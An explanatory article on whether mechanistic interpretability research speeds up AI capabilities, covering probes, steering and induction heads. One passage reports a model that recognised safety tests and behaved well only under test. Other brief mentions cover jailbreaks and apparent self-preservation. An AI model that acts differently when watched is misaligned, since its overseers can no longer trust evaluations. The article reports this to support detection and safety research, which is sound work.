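# Capabilities spillover from mechanistic interpretability

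## Looking inside models, and the claim about spillover

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. The first researchers in the field worked on image models in the 2010s, and around 2021 researchers turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The field was still small in 2025, when Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on it full time.

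Many of those people came to the subject because they worry about dangerous AI and want to check what a system has learned before anyone depends on it. But a developer who can see why a model fails may also be able to fix it, which usually makes the model more capable. This side effect is called capabilities spillover, though many writers say "capabilities externalities". It is a gain in what AI systems can do, or in how soon they can do it, that comes from research with another purpose. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about whether interpretability has this effect, and whether it should change what they work on or publish.

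### Why there is no faulty line to look up

A food-delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, uses this example in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to show how differently language models are made. Developers choose an architecture, data and a training algorithm. Training then adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, a little at a time so that the output comes closer to the examples in the data. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can summarise a contract or write a program, but nobody has written down the steps it follows. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah, who did much to found mechanistic interpretability, with the remark that people grow these systems more than they build them.

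*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the team that develops the Qwen models at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a model that starts answering an English question in English, then slips into Chinese partway through. In ordinary software, an engineer would search the code for the place that sets the output language. A language model has no such place, and none of its parameters is labeled "language". As Goodfire complains, a broken model also produces no error message. Developers therefore usually retrain the model on different data.

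That response is a black-box method, meaning it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. For the Chinese answer, the engineer might collect many English conversations with purely English replies, train the model on them, and check whether the fault has become rarer. This often works well, but the engineer still doesn't know why the model switched languages.

The phrase "black box" is a little misleading. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, pointed out in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that anyone who has the model can read every parameter and every intermediate result. But these are lists of numbers, and nobody knows what most of them mean.

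### The basic tools

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the model's parameters, activations change with the prompt, so they are the natural place to look for what went wrong in a particular answer.

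Interpretability researchers mainly study the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The residual stream is a list of numbers that the model keeps at each token position. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, and the model makes its prediction from the final state. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 36 layers. We write *h* for the list at one layer and one position, and picture it as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

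A feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this text is in Chinese". The further *h* points along the direction, the more strongly the feature is active. Some individual entries, or neurons, stand for one property, but most respond to several unrelated things because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Most of the tools depend on the working hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions.

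How does anyone find the directions? The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a few active features out of many thousands:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned, and each *z* is the amount of that direction in *h*. The designers force nearly all the *z*'s to be zero. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the Qwen Team trained autoencoders with about 65,000 directions at each layer, of which at most 50 or 100 can be active at once. A person or another language model then reads the passages where a direction is most active and writes a short label for it.

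The ≈ sign is there because the rewriting always loses something, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this error shows no sign of going away. The inventory of features is also incomplete. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but suspected that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

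To find out why the answer switched into Chinese, the Qwen Team ran the faulty text through an autoencoder and ranked the features by how active they were. A Chinese-language feature, number 6159, was highly active, so the engineer now has a specific feature that may be the cause.

If the engineer already knows which property to look for, it is simpler to use a probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the model's activations. To build one for the running example, the engineer would save *h* from several hundred answers, label those in which the model went on to switch language, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high for the labelled cases and low for the rest. Probes are older than mechanistic interpretability. Unlike the autoencoder, they need labelled examples, and a probe that predicts well shows only that the information is present in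 *h*, not that the model uses it. In the DeepMind team's experience, autoencoders are good for finding things nobody thought to look for, but a researcher who already has a specific question does better to build a dataset.

Finding out whether a feature does anything requires an intervention. Steering means adding or subtracting a feature direction while the model runs, to change its behaviour. The usual formula is

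h' = h + αd

where *h* is the state of the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, *d* is the feature's direction, α (alpha) is a number that sets how strong the push is, and *h'* is the altered state that the remaining layers go on to process. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it. The parameters stay as they were, so an engineer who stops adding αd has the old model back.

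If *d* has length 1, the amount of *h* along *d* is the dot product *h·d*, and steering changes it to *h·d* + α. The part of *h* at right angles to *d* doesn't change. If *h·d* is 8 for the Chinese direction, α = −8 brings it to zero. The effect on the model's text is harder to predict. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, the same fixed vector can have different effects in different contexts, since the outcome also depends on the rest of *h* and on the computation in later layers.

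The direction *d* can also be found without an autoencoder. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) takes two short prompts with opposite meanings, such as one about love and one about hate, and uses the difference between their activations as the steering vector. A common variant uses the difference between the average activations for two groups of examples. The best-known demonstration of steering is probably Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations after researchers turned up the feature for it.

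Ablation is removing a component or direction to test whether it causes a behaviour. For a single direction, this means setting α = −(h·d) for each h, which gives h' = h − (h·d)d and removes the feature entirely. The Qwen Team did something close to this when they suppressed feature 6159 during generation. The Chinese text disappeared and the answer stayed in English as intended. This is much better evidence than the ranking that the feature caused the fault, since a feature can be active alongside a fault without contributing to it. However, it is only one published case, which the Qwen Team chose as an illustration.

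To find out why the Chinese feature was active on an English question, the engineer would need to trace a circuit, which is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei describes one that Anthropic's researchers traced in Claude. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". A circuit for the language fault would show which earlier features had increased the activation of feature 6159. The Qwen Team's example identifies only the feature, which was enough to suppress the fault.

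### What safety researchers want from the tools

An AI system that was deceiving its developers would behave well whenever it could tell that they were testing it, so watching its behaviour is a poor way to detect deception. Amodei compares it to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. If the intention to deceive leaves some trace in the activations, a researcher who can read them has evidence that does not depend on the model's answers.

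Something like this problem came up before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, when Anthropic ran its standard tests for misaligned behaviour (behaviour at odds with what the developers intend) and the rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests and picked the most ethical action when it was in one. Anthropic's interpretability researchers built a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. They did this without an autoencoder and with only a patchy understanding of what was going on inside the model.

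In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda says he wants developers to use interpretability to test models, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. Whether a monitoring method is practical depends almost entirely on its cost, since a check as expensive as running Gemini, Google's model, would double the budget for running it. Probes are cheap enough. In one of his team's experiments, users got a model to comply with harmful requests by using jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat its refusals. The model's activations still indicated that the request was harmful, and a probe could detect this even though the model complied. In an investigation of another incident, Nanda's team examined a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and concluded that it was confused.

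Nanda once hoped researchers might understand nearly everything important in a model, and so guarantee that it was not deceptive. He no longer expects that, and his team has given up full reverse-engineering as its main goal in favour of narrower problems with measurable results.

Those results need not concern safety. Researchers in the field have long counted better models among their aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey et al., 2025), a survey of the field's unsolved questions, has sections on controlling AI systems and predicting their behavior, followed by one on improving training and inference (running a trained model) and making better use of the mechanisms that models have learned (section 3.4). Goodfire also lists debugging, editing and efficiency alongside safety auditing, though it sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in listing many uses.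 In the same essay that makes the safety case, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for commercial advantage and invited competitors who disliked the idea to invest in it themselves.

### The claim in five premises

The worry that interpretability makes AI stronger is nearly as old as the safety case for it. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks) addresses whether interpretability speeds up capabilities and concludes that it probably does. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, hoped that researchers would one day design models from an understanding of why they work, instead of trying things to see what scores well. The post treats that as a benefit for safety, since people who understand a design also know better where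 it will fail. It would benefit performance for the same reason. On Olah's view, if deliberate design never caught up with trial and error, neither the safety benefit nor the acceleration would appear, but auditing would still be useful.

A later post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, says more bluntly that if people understand AI systems better, the understanding will lead to capability advances as well as to safety. The claim has five premises once it is spelled out and joined to the question of what to do about it.

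1. Interpretability tools reveal the causes of a model's failures.
2. Knowing the cause of a failure makes the repair cheaper.
3. Capabilities teams, the people at AI developers whose job is to make models perform better, adopt what is cheaper.
4. A slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the world through years of growing effects and not in one jump, leaves time for that adoption.
5. The spillover that results changes which interpretability research is worth doing.

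The premises are different kinds of claim, and someone can accept one and reject the next. Feature 6159 illustrates the first. The second is a comparison, so suppressing that feature is not evidence either way until someone compares the resources it took with those needed to collect more English data and retrain. Olah, commenting under Hubinger's post, doubted that interpretability was close to comparing favorably with such alternatives in 2019. He saw a large gap between principled design and the methods then in use, so he expected safety to benefit well before capabilities sped up. The third premise concerns what engineers do under deadlines, and the fourth depends on how quickly AI advances.

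The fifth involves a value judgement, and people who agree about everything before it still disagree here. Olah conceded some acceleration but bet that the good would outweigh the harm. Hubinger argued in the comments that even opening a faster path to AGI could be worth it if that path was safer, because developers in a hurry would then take it. The LessWrong writer Raemon was uneasy about this because a partial understanding might be just enough to build a powerful system but too little to make it safe, which would be worse than no understanding. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* goes further and treats spillover as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research.

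## What counts as capabilities spillover

Interpretability research causes spillover only if AI systems would otherwise have been less capable, or would have become as capable later. This is a counterfactual test: it compares what happened with what would have happened if nobody had done the research. Write T for the date on which some system first reaches a given level of capability, and T₀ for the date on which one would have got there without the interpretability work. The spillover at that level, measured in time, is

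T₀ − T

Suppose a finding about circuits leads one team to a better model design in March, and a rival team would have found the same design in July by trying out alternatives. The spillover is the four-month speedup, not everything the design later achieves, because the rival would have found the design in July anyway. If the rival would also have found it in March, the spillover is zero, however good the new models are.

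Nobody can observe T₀, so anyone who claims spillover has to estimate T₀ from what other teams were trying at the time and how close they were to succeeding.

A citation is weak evidence of spillover. Researchers who propose a new model design may cite an interpretability paper because it gave them the idea, or because it explains a design they had already reached by trial and error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide*, an online guide to making interpretability more useful in practice, cites an analysis by Mosbach and colleagues (2024), who found that other researchers often cite interpretability papers but that the practical influence on later work is limited. Most of the citations are conceptual and don't attribute any change in training, architecture or evaluation to the cited paper. Researchers' later accounts of how they arrived at a design are also weak evidence, because they mostly cover designs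 that worked. Spillover can also happen without a citation, since an engineer who uses a probe to find a fault in a model and fixes it before release has no particular reason to write a paper.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses the December 2022 paper on H3, a language-model design meant to handle longer texts, which credited earlier work on induction heads (circuits that continue a repeated pattern) as an inspiration. One commenter replied that authors had credited interpretability before, but that as far as they knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. Most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping once the networks get bigger. The commenter added that because so few advances last, each case provides little evidence, and that a lasting one could matter a great deal. The thread lists attention, residual connections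 and layer normalisation among the structures that have lasted, and nearly every language model now uses them.

The test can mislead when applied to one paper at a time. If two groups publish the same finding in the same month, removing either paper changes nothing, but removing both might delay the finding by a year. So a researcher deciding whether to publish should imagine the world without their own paper, while someone judging the whole field should imagine it without any of the field's papers. The AI safety company Conjecture is uneasy about how people use the single-paper version. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, published by Conjecture, treats "others would soon do the same work" as a dangerous argument. Its example is Paul Christiano's defence of research on training models from human feedback. He thought this research was not very important to developers' revenue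 because simpler methods worked nearly as well. Conjecture holds that such work does much more harm than it appears to. Anyone who makes the argument should at least estimate how soon others would do the work.

The definition also requires that the research had another purpose, which is harder to establish than a date. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Nate Soares asked people to stop advancing the frontier directly and for its own sake. He exempted alignment researchers (those trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) who advance capabilities only as a regretted side effect. A commenter objected that no reader of the post would think they were advancing capabilities for their own sake. Purpose is even harder to judge at companies, since Anthropic wants its interpretability research to serve both safety and sales. Someone who worries about speed would care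 about the research's effect on T, regardless of what the researchers intended.

### Four routes to a capabilities team

The most visible route is model design, where researchers learn how a trained network does something and use that insight to build a better one. The H3 architecture may be an example. Such an insight can spread to every developer's models at once, and researchers usually publish it in a paper that others can debate.

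Debugging is a less visible route. Engineers use a tool to find the cause of a fault in one model, as the Qwen Team did with the Chinese-language feature. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that turned out to flatter its users, expert testers said it felt "off". Goodfire suggests that good internal debugging tools might have made it possible to trace that impression to something specific. This is a guess about a tool OpenAI didn't have, so the example shows only how spillover could happen this way.

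Developers can also use a model's internal signals in training, for example by rewarding the model according to a probe's score. Unlike steering, this changes the model's parameters, so the effect remains after they stop using the tool.

The last route is through people. Some students drawn to interpretability go on to do capabilities work, and a well-known interpretability team may help a company recruit. In the comments on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, one writer said that anyone trying to build AGI as fast as possible would want to hire Chris Olah, and noted that machine-learning courses often use his articles. A second thought that courses pick them because they are interesting and well presented. The two then discussed a bet on whether any of Olah's interpretability pieces would make the top ten if good engineers were asked what to read to get better at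 their job. The second put the odds at about 4 to 1 against, and the first wanted 2-to-1 odds before betting on Olah.

Researchers can also move in the opposite direction, from ordinary machine learning into interpretability. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne wrote in the same discussion that colleagues in the department were already publishing many ordinary machine-learning papers. If they switched to interpretability, they would probably choose topics useful for both safety and capabilities, which the mathematician still considered an improvement on their current work. By the counterfactual test, that is right if the work they gave up would have advanced capabilities more.

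Spillover is different from misuse, in which someone uses knowledge of a model's internals to remove one of its safeguards. Misuse makes the model more dangerous in that person's hands, but it gives the model no new capabilities and doesn't help any developer build its next model sooner.

### Repair, ceiling gain and cost gain

"The model got better" can mean several things. A repair fixes a failure on a task the model could already do some of the time. A ceiling gain lets a model do something no earlier model could. An efficiency gain produces the same result with less money, computation or labour.

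James Payor, another commenter on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?*, worried about cost gains because he expected developers to spend the savings on larger, more complicated networks that nobody understands. Better understanding might, for example, help someone store a network's parameters at lower precision so that it runs faster. He admitted that his examples weren't great, but the arithmetic supports his concern. A developer who cuts the cost of a training run by 20% can buy 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much training with the same budget, and if the larger run does something new, the cost gain becomes a ceiling gain.

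The model that slips into Chinese is an easy case. It could already answer in English and usually did, so suppressing the feature is a repair. But if an automatic grader marks every Chinese answer wrong, the repaired model will score higher on a benchmark even though it has learned nothing new. One way to check whether a higher score reflects a new capability is to run the old model on the same question many times. If some of its answers are right, the new tool made the model more consistent. If none are, it is more plausible that the tool raised the ceiling on what the model can do.

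A change that makes a model invent fewer facts is harder to classify. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. After the change, it gets 68 right and 10 wrong, and says it doesn't know the other 22. This is a repair, because the model has become much more trustworthy while answering slightly fewer questions correctly. But a developer could also reduce the number of invented facts by teaching the model more real ones, so that it gets 90 right and 10 wrong. Both models give 10 false answers, so a reader can't tell from that number alone which kind of change took place.

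Developers train models on examples of harmful requests and proper refusals, which take time to collect. If an interpretability tool shows which examples are worth collecting, the developer can reach the same level of safety for less money. The size of the capabilities spillover depends on how much of the budget went to safety data. If the share was 2% and the tool halves it, the developer has about 1% more to spend on everything else. The saving matters more if safety training was delaying the release. The developer might also spend the saving on more safety work, which would make the model safer for the same total budget without improving its capabilities.

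### When reliability is a capability

Many of the gains people hope for from interpretability are repairs, so estimates of spillover depend heavily on whether repairs count as capabilities improvements. One commenter on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* counted getting AI systems to perform a wider range of economically useful tasks as "improving capabilities". By that definition, a repair counts whenever it makes a product usable. A narrower definition limits capabilities to general abilities such as reasoning, planning and accurate prediction, and treats commercial value separately.

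Long tasks are a problem for the narrower usage. Suppose a model has to complete 100 steps in a row, and any mistake ruins the result. If it fails 1% of the time at each step, and the failures are independent, it finishes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the failure rate falls to 0.1%, the probability rises to about 90%. The improved model can't do any step that the original couldn't, but someone who wanted the whole task done would say that only the improved model can do it. With 1,000 steps, the original model almost never finishes, while the improved one still does so more than a third of the time. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller, but making a common step more reliable can still produce a ceiling gain on a long task.

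Commercial value is a weaker reason to count reliability as a capability gain. A dependable product earns more, the developer invests the money, and stronger models arrive sooner, which affects T. But the same is true of nearly anything that makes customers more willing to buy, including a good privacy policy, so it gives no particular reason to worry about interpretability. It seems better to count a repair as a capability gain when it lets a system finish tasks it used to fail, and to estimate the effect of extra revenue separately.

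### The 2023 exchange and the attempt to measure entanglement

A commenter on *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* argued that capabilities and alignment research can't be cleanly separated. The first example was interpretability, which, if successful, would produce debugging tools "of the type known to be very useful for capability progress". Computer graphics engineers can inspect every stage of their pipeline in detail, and the commenter thought it insane that people build complex neural networks without comparable tools.

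Another commenter focused on the phrase "known to be" and asked for one example of a substantial state-of-the-art advance on which this kind of research had been a decisive influence. The commenter said that a conceivable influence wasn't enough, and that the track record showed almost no effect on capabilities. The best answer anyone gave was Hyena, a successor to H3 that also cites the work on induction heads. Even this example was conditional, since Hyena might allow much longer inputs if it worked as well as described in its paper.

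The sceptic had the stronger case on the evidence available in 2023. An analogy with graphics is a reason to look for spillover, but it doesn't establish that any has occurred. Still, "decisive" is a demanding standard for a debugging tool, which might sometimes save a week of work or prevent a failed training run without ever being the reason for an advance.

Interpretability's track record with weak tools may not apply to strong ones. A commenter on *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* agreed that interpretability had almost no effect on capabilities, but said this was because it wasn't good yet. The commenter would expect large capability gains if researchers could work out how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses its moves and write the method by hand as an ordinary program. On this view, understanding a network helps people aim it about as much as it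 helps them improve it, because "it's all one tech tree". *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which doubts most of the proposed safety uses, likewise warns that interpretability that succeeded for safety could also be useful for capabilities. The reply in the AlphaGo thread was that improving training is hard even for the many people who try, so research with another aim is unlikely to do it by accident. That is a fair point about new training methods, but it seems less convincing about debugging, where engineers use interpretability to improve the model deliberately.

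The sceptic in the 2023 exchange also suggested settling such arguments by measuring how an intervention affects both general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks, and a safety measure, such as how well it detects hidden behaviour planted in a model. Research produces differential progress if it advances safety by a larger proportion than capabilities, and these measurements could show whether it does.

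Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made a related proposal for benchmarks, the standard tests by which researchers compare models. They wanted to know whether tests sold as measures of safety were really measuring general capability, in which case a developer could present a merely stronger model as a safer one. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks covering things like mathematics, medical questions and common sense. After rescaling each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, they computed the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. In symbols,

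capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

where B is the table of rescaled results, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This one number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. The large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, this is

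ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come out in the same order except that the top two swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They treated anything under 40% as low, and turned every safety score round where necessary so that higher meant safer.

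| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions on long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving helpful answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
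| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |

Four of these tests track capability at least as closely as the capability benchmarks track each other. The two bias tests are much more independent of capability. Ren and colleagues also describe the last two correlations as low, which is a little misleading, because −66.8% is a strong correlation. The more capable models flattered their users more. Scaling up clearly wasn't going to reduce this flattery, so a method that did would be a good candidate for differential progress.

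The results on calibration are relevant to the model that invents fewer facts. A well-calibrated model that claims to be 70% sure is right 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy, measured directly, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5%. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the probabilities a model assigns and what turns out to be true, so a model can do well on it just by knowing more answers. Two teams could therefore both report better calibration when one had taught its model to admit ignorance and the other had trained a more knowledgeable model.

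These figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and newer ones may behave differently. A larger problem for interpretability is that the method scores finished models and doesn't measure how quickly developers produced them. If a tool lets engineers find a fault in a day instead of a week, the next model may come out sooner with exactly the same scores, leaving every correlation in the table unchanged. A correlation across models also can't show that working on one property improves the other. Flattery and capability rose together, for example, but that doesn't show that making a model flatter people would make it better at mathematics.

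Measuring the effect on research speed would take a different kind of experiment. A developer could give comparable teams the same faulty models to repair. Half the teams would use interpretability tools, and the other half would use the best black-box methods. The developer would then compare how long the repairs took and how well the repaired models performed. The results from the teams without the tools would give an estimate of T₀, at least for debugging.

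## How findings about circuits have fed into model design

Model design is the best-documented route from interpretability to capabilities, and the most often cited case begins with induction heads. Elhage and colleagues found these circuits in 2021 in transformers with only two layers. At the end of 2022, a group mainly at Stanford drew on them to design a new kind of language model, and several later architectures used the same idea.

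### How an induction head works

The layers of a transformer contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position a head computes three lists of numbers from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query at position *i* and the key at an earlier position *j* determine how much *i* takes from *j*:

weight on j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

The sum runs over every position up to and including *i*, so the weights add up to 1. The head's output at *i* is the weighted average of the values.

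Take the sequence A B C A, where each letter is a token. An induction head predicts B, because B came after A last time. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, and the two work like this:

1. In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies that token across. The residual stream at position 2 now records that the current token is B and that the one before it was A.
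2. In the later layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the copied information about previous tokens. Position 2 is the only one with A in that slot, so it receives nearly all the weight.
3. The head copies the value at position 2, which encodes B, and B becomes more probable as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, even a pair that never occurred in the training data, but it can also lead to wrong predictions. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model got better at finishing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both earlier times.

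"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text. It measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, where loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Early in training the difference was below 0.15. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed, it jumped to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49).

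Two things can appear together without one causing the other. Perhaps this was simply when the models learned to combine layers, which would help with many tasks at once. So Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. An induction head normally needs two layers because its key has to carry information about the previous token, and they supplied that directly by mixing each key with the one before it:

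new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns for each head. One-layer models, which had shown little in-context learning, now developed it, and deeper models developed it sooner. When the researchers ablated induction heads in small models that consist only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) has no ablations for its largest models and describes that part of its evidence as correlational. Later work has partly filled this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters can learn the pattern in artificial token sequences. With their induction heads ablated, the two smaller models did no better than chance. The largest still beat chance, though its accuracy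 fell severely. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. These models are still small, and an artificial task may depend on induction heads more than ordinary text does.

### From a circuit to a test

Attention is expensive on long texts because the model compares every position with every earlier one. If the text doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples. A state space model (SSM) avoids this by carrying a summary of fixed size from one position to the next:

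xᵢ = A xᵢ₋₁ + B uᵢ

yᵢ = C xᵢ + D uᵢ

Here *u* is the input, *x* is the summary (called the state), *y* is the output, and A to D are matrices learned during training. By 2022 these models did well on audio and time series but worse than transformers on language. It wasn't clear whether the design was at fault or whether people had just spent more money and tuning on transformers.

Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, adopting Olsson and colleagues' argument that these tasks matter for language. In the induction head task, a string of random tokens contains a special marker that appears again at the end, and the model has to give the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then a letter, and has to give the number paired with that letter. If the letter is "a", the answer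 is 2.

The table gives their results for small two-layer models on the two tasks, and for 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. The last column is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
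|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older SSM) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older SSM) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

From the failures of the older designs, Fu and colleagues concluded that SSMs lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular token, and comparing tokens at different places in the text. They built the H3 layer to provide both. Like attention, it computes queries Q, keys K and values V, but it combines them with two SSMs:

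output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V )

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the sequence "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the shift SSM delays each key by one step, so the key for "a" arrives together with the value for "2". Multiplying them records the pair, which the diagonal SSM keeps in its state for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, multiplying the diagonal SSM's output by the query for "a" retrieves the 2.

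The one-step delay does what the earlier head does in the induction circuit. It also closely resembles the mixed keys that Olsson's team had tried. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch how a two-layer transformer solves associative recall, name the induction-head paper as their inspiration, and observe that the first attention layer approximates a shift. This is much closer to direct use of a circuit than a passing citation would be. They also say that the layer was loosely inspired by linear attention, an older approximation to attention that takes less compute.

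H3 closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point perplexity gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. Its advantage over Gated State Spaces was much smaller in hybrid models, which include some attention. Adding two ordinary attention layers to Gated State Spaces improved its perplexity by 4.2 points, even though that design had failed both tests, and left it only 0.2 points behind the H3 hybrid. An engineer willing to keep a little attention could have had most of the benefit without knowing about induction heads.

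The practical attraction of H3 was its speed. With prompts of 1,536 tokens, a hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated 1,240 tokens per second, compared with 520 for a similar transformer. That speed comes from the fixed-size state, which SSMs already had. The work on induction heads improved their predictions.

### Where the tests misled

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) extended this approach with harder tasks, using longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and called them "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks". Its architecture, Hyena, replaces the SSMs with long convolutions, which combine inputs from different positions using weights that depend on the distance between them. On associative recall over 64,000 tokens, Hyena scored 100% and a transformer 26.7%. At 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2% and H3 0.6%, while the transformer no longer fitted in memory.

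On ordinary text the gain was smaller. A Hyena model with 355 million parameters reached a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a GPT-style transformer of the same size. Poli and colleagues put the reduction in training computation at 20%, although the totals they list come to about 18%. Their smallest models showed almost no reduction. Hyena ran faster than a well-optimised attention program only once texts reached a length somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens.

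By the end of 2023, some architectures passed the recall tests almost perfectly and seemed to come close to transformers on real text. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 models on the same data to measure the remaining gap (*Zoology*, 2023). They separated tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the passage from all the others. For example, after reading "Hakuna Matata! It means no worries", a model should predict "worries" after a later "no". Such tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the gap between attention and the other architectures. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model twenty times its size.

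The artificial tests had not revealed this weakness because they were too easy. Each sequence contained only one question, always at the same place, and the tests used fewer than 50 different tokens. Real text may require several recalls at different distances, from a far larger vocabulary. A convolution handles this badly because training fixes its weights for each distance, whereas attention computes its weights for each text.

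Arora and colleagues wrote a harder test, multi-query associative recall, and found that models could close most of the gap by applying attention only to the repeated tokens in a few layers. They found this by carefully measuring outputs, without needing to trace a circuit, and the result corrected a conclusion that researchers had drawn with the help of a circuit.

### Mamba and Based

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, tackled the same weakness in a different way. An ordinary SSM updates its state by the same rule at every token, so it can't choose what to remember. Mamba computes part of the rule from the token it is reading. In the simplest case, where the state is a single number and A is −1, the update is

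xᵢ = e^(−Δ) xᵢ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δ)) B uᵢ

where Δ (delta) depends on the current token. If Δ is 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its old content and takes in almost nothing, so the model has in effect ignored the token. If Δ is 3, only 5% of the old content survives and the new token takes its place.

Gu and Dao say they designed Mamba using intuition from two artificial tasks. One was the induction head task, on which Mamba kept working on sequences of over a million tokens. The other was selective copying, a modified version of an older memory test in which a network must repeat its input. In their own evaluations, a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size.

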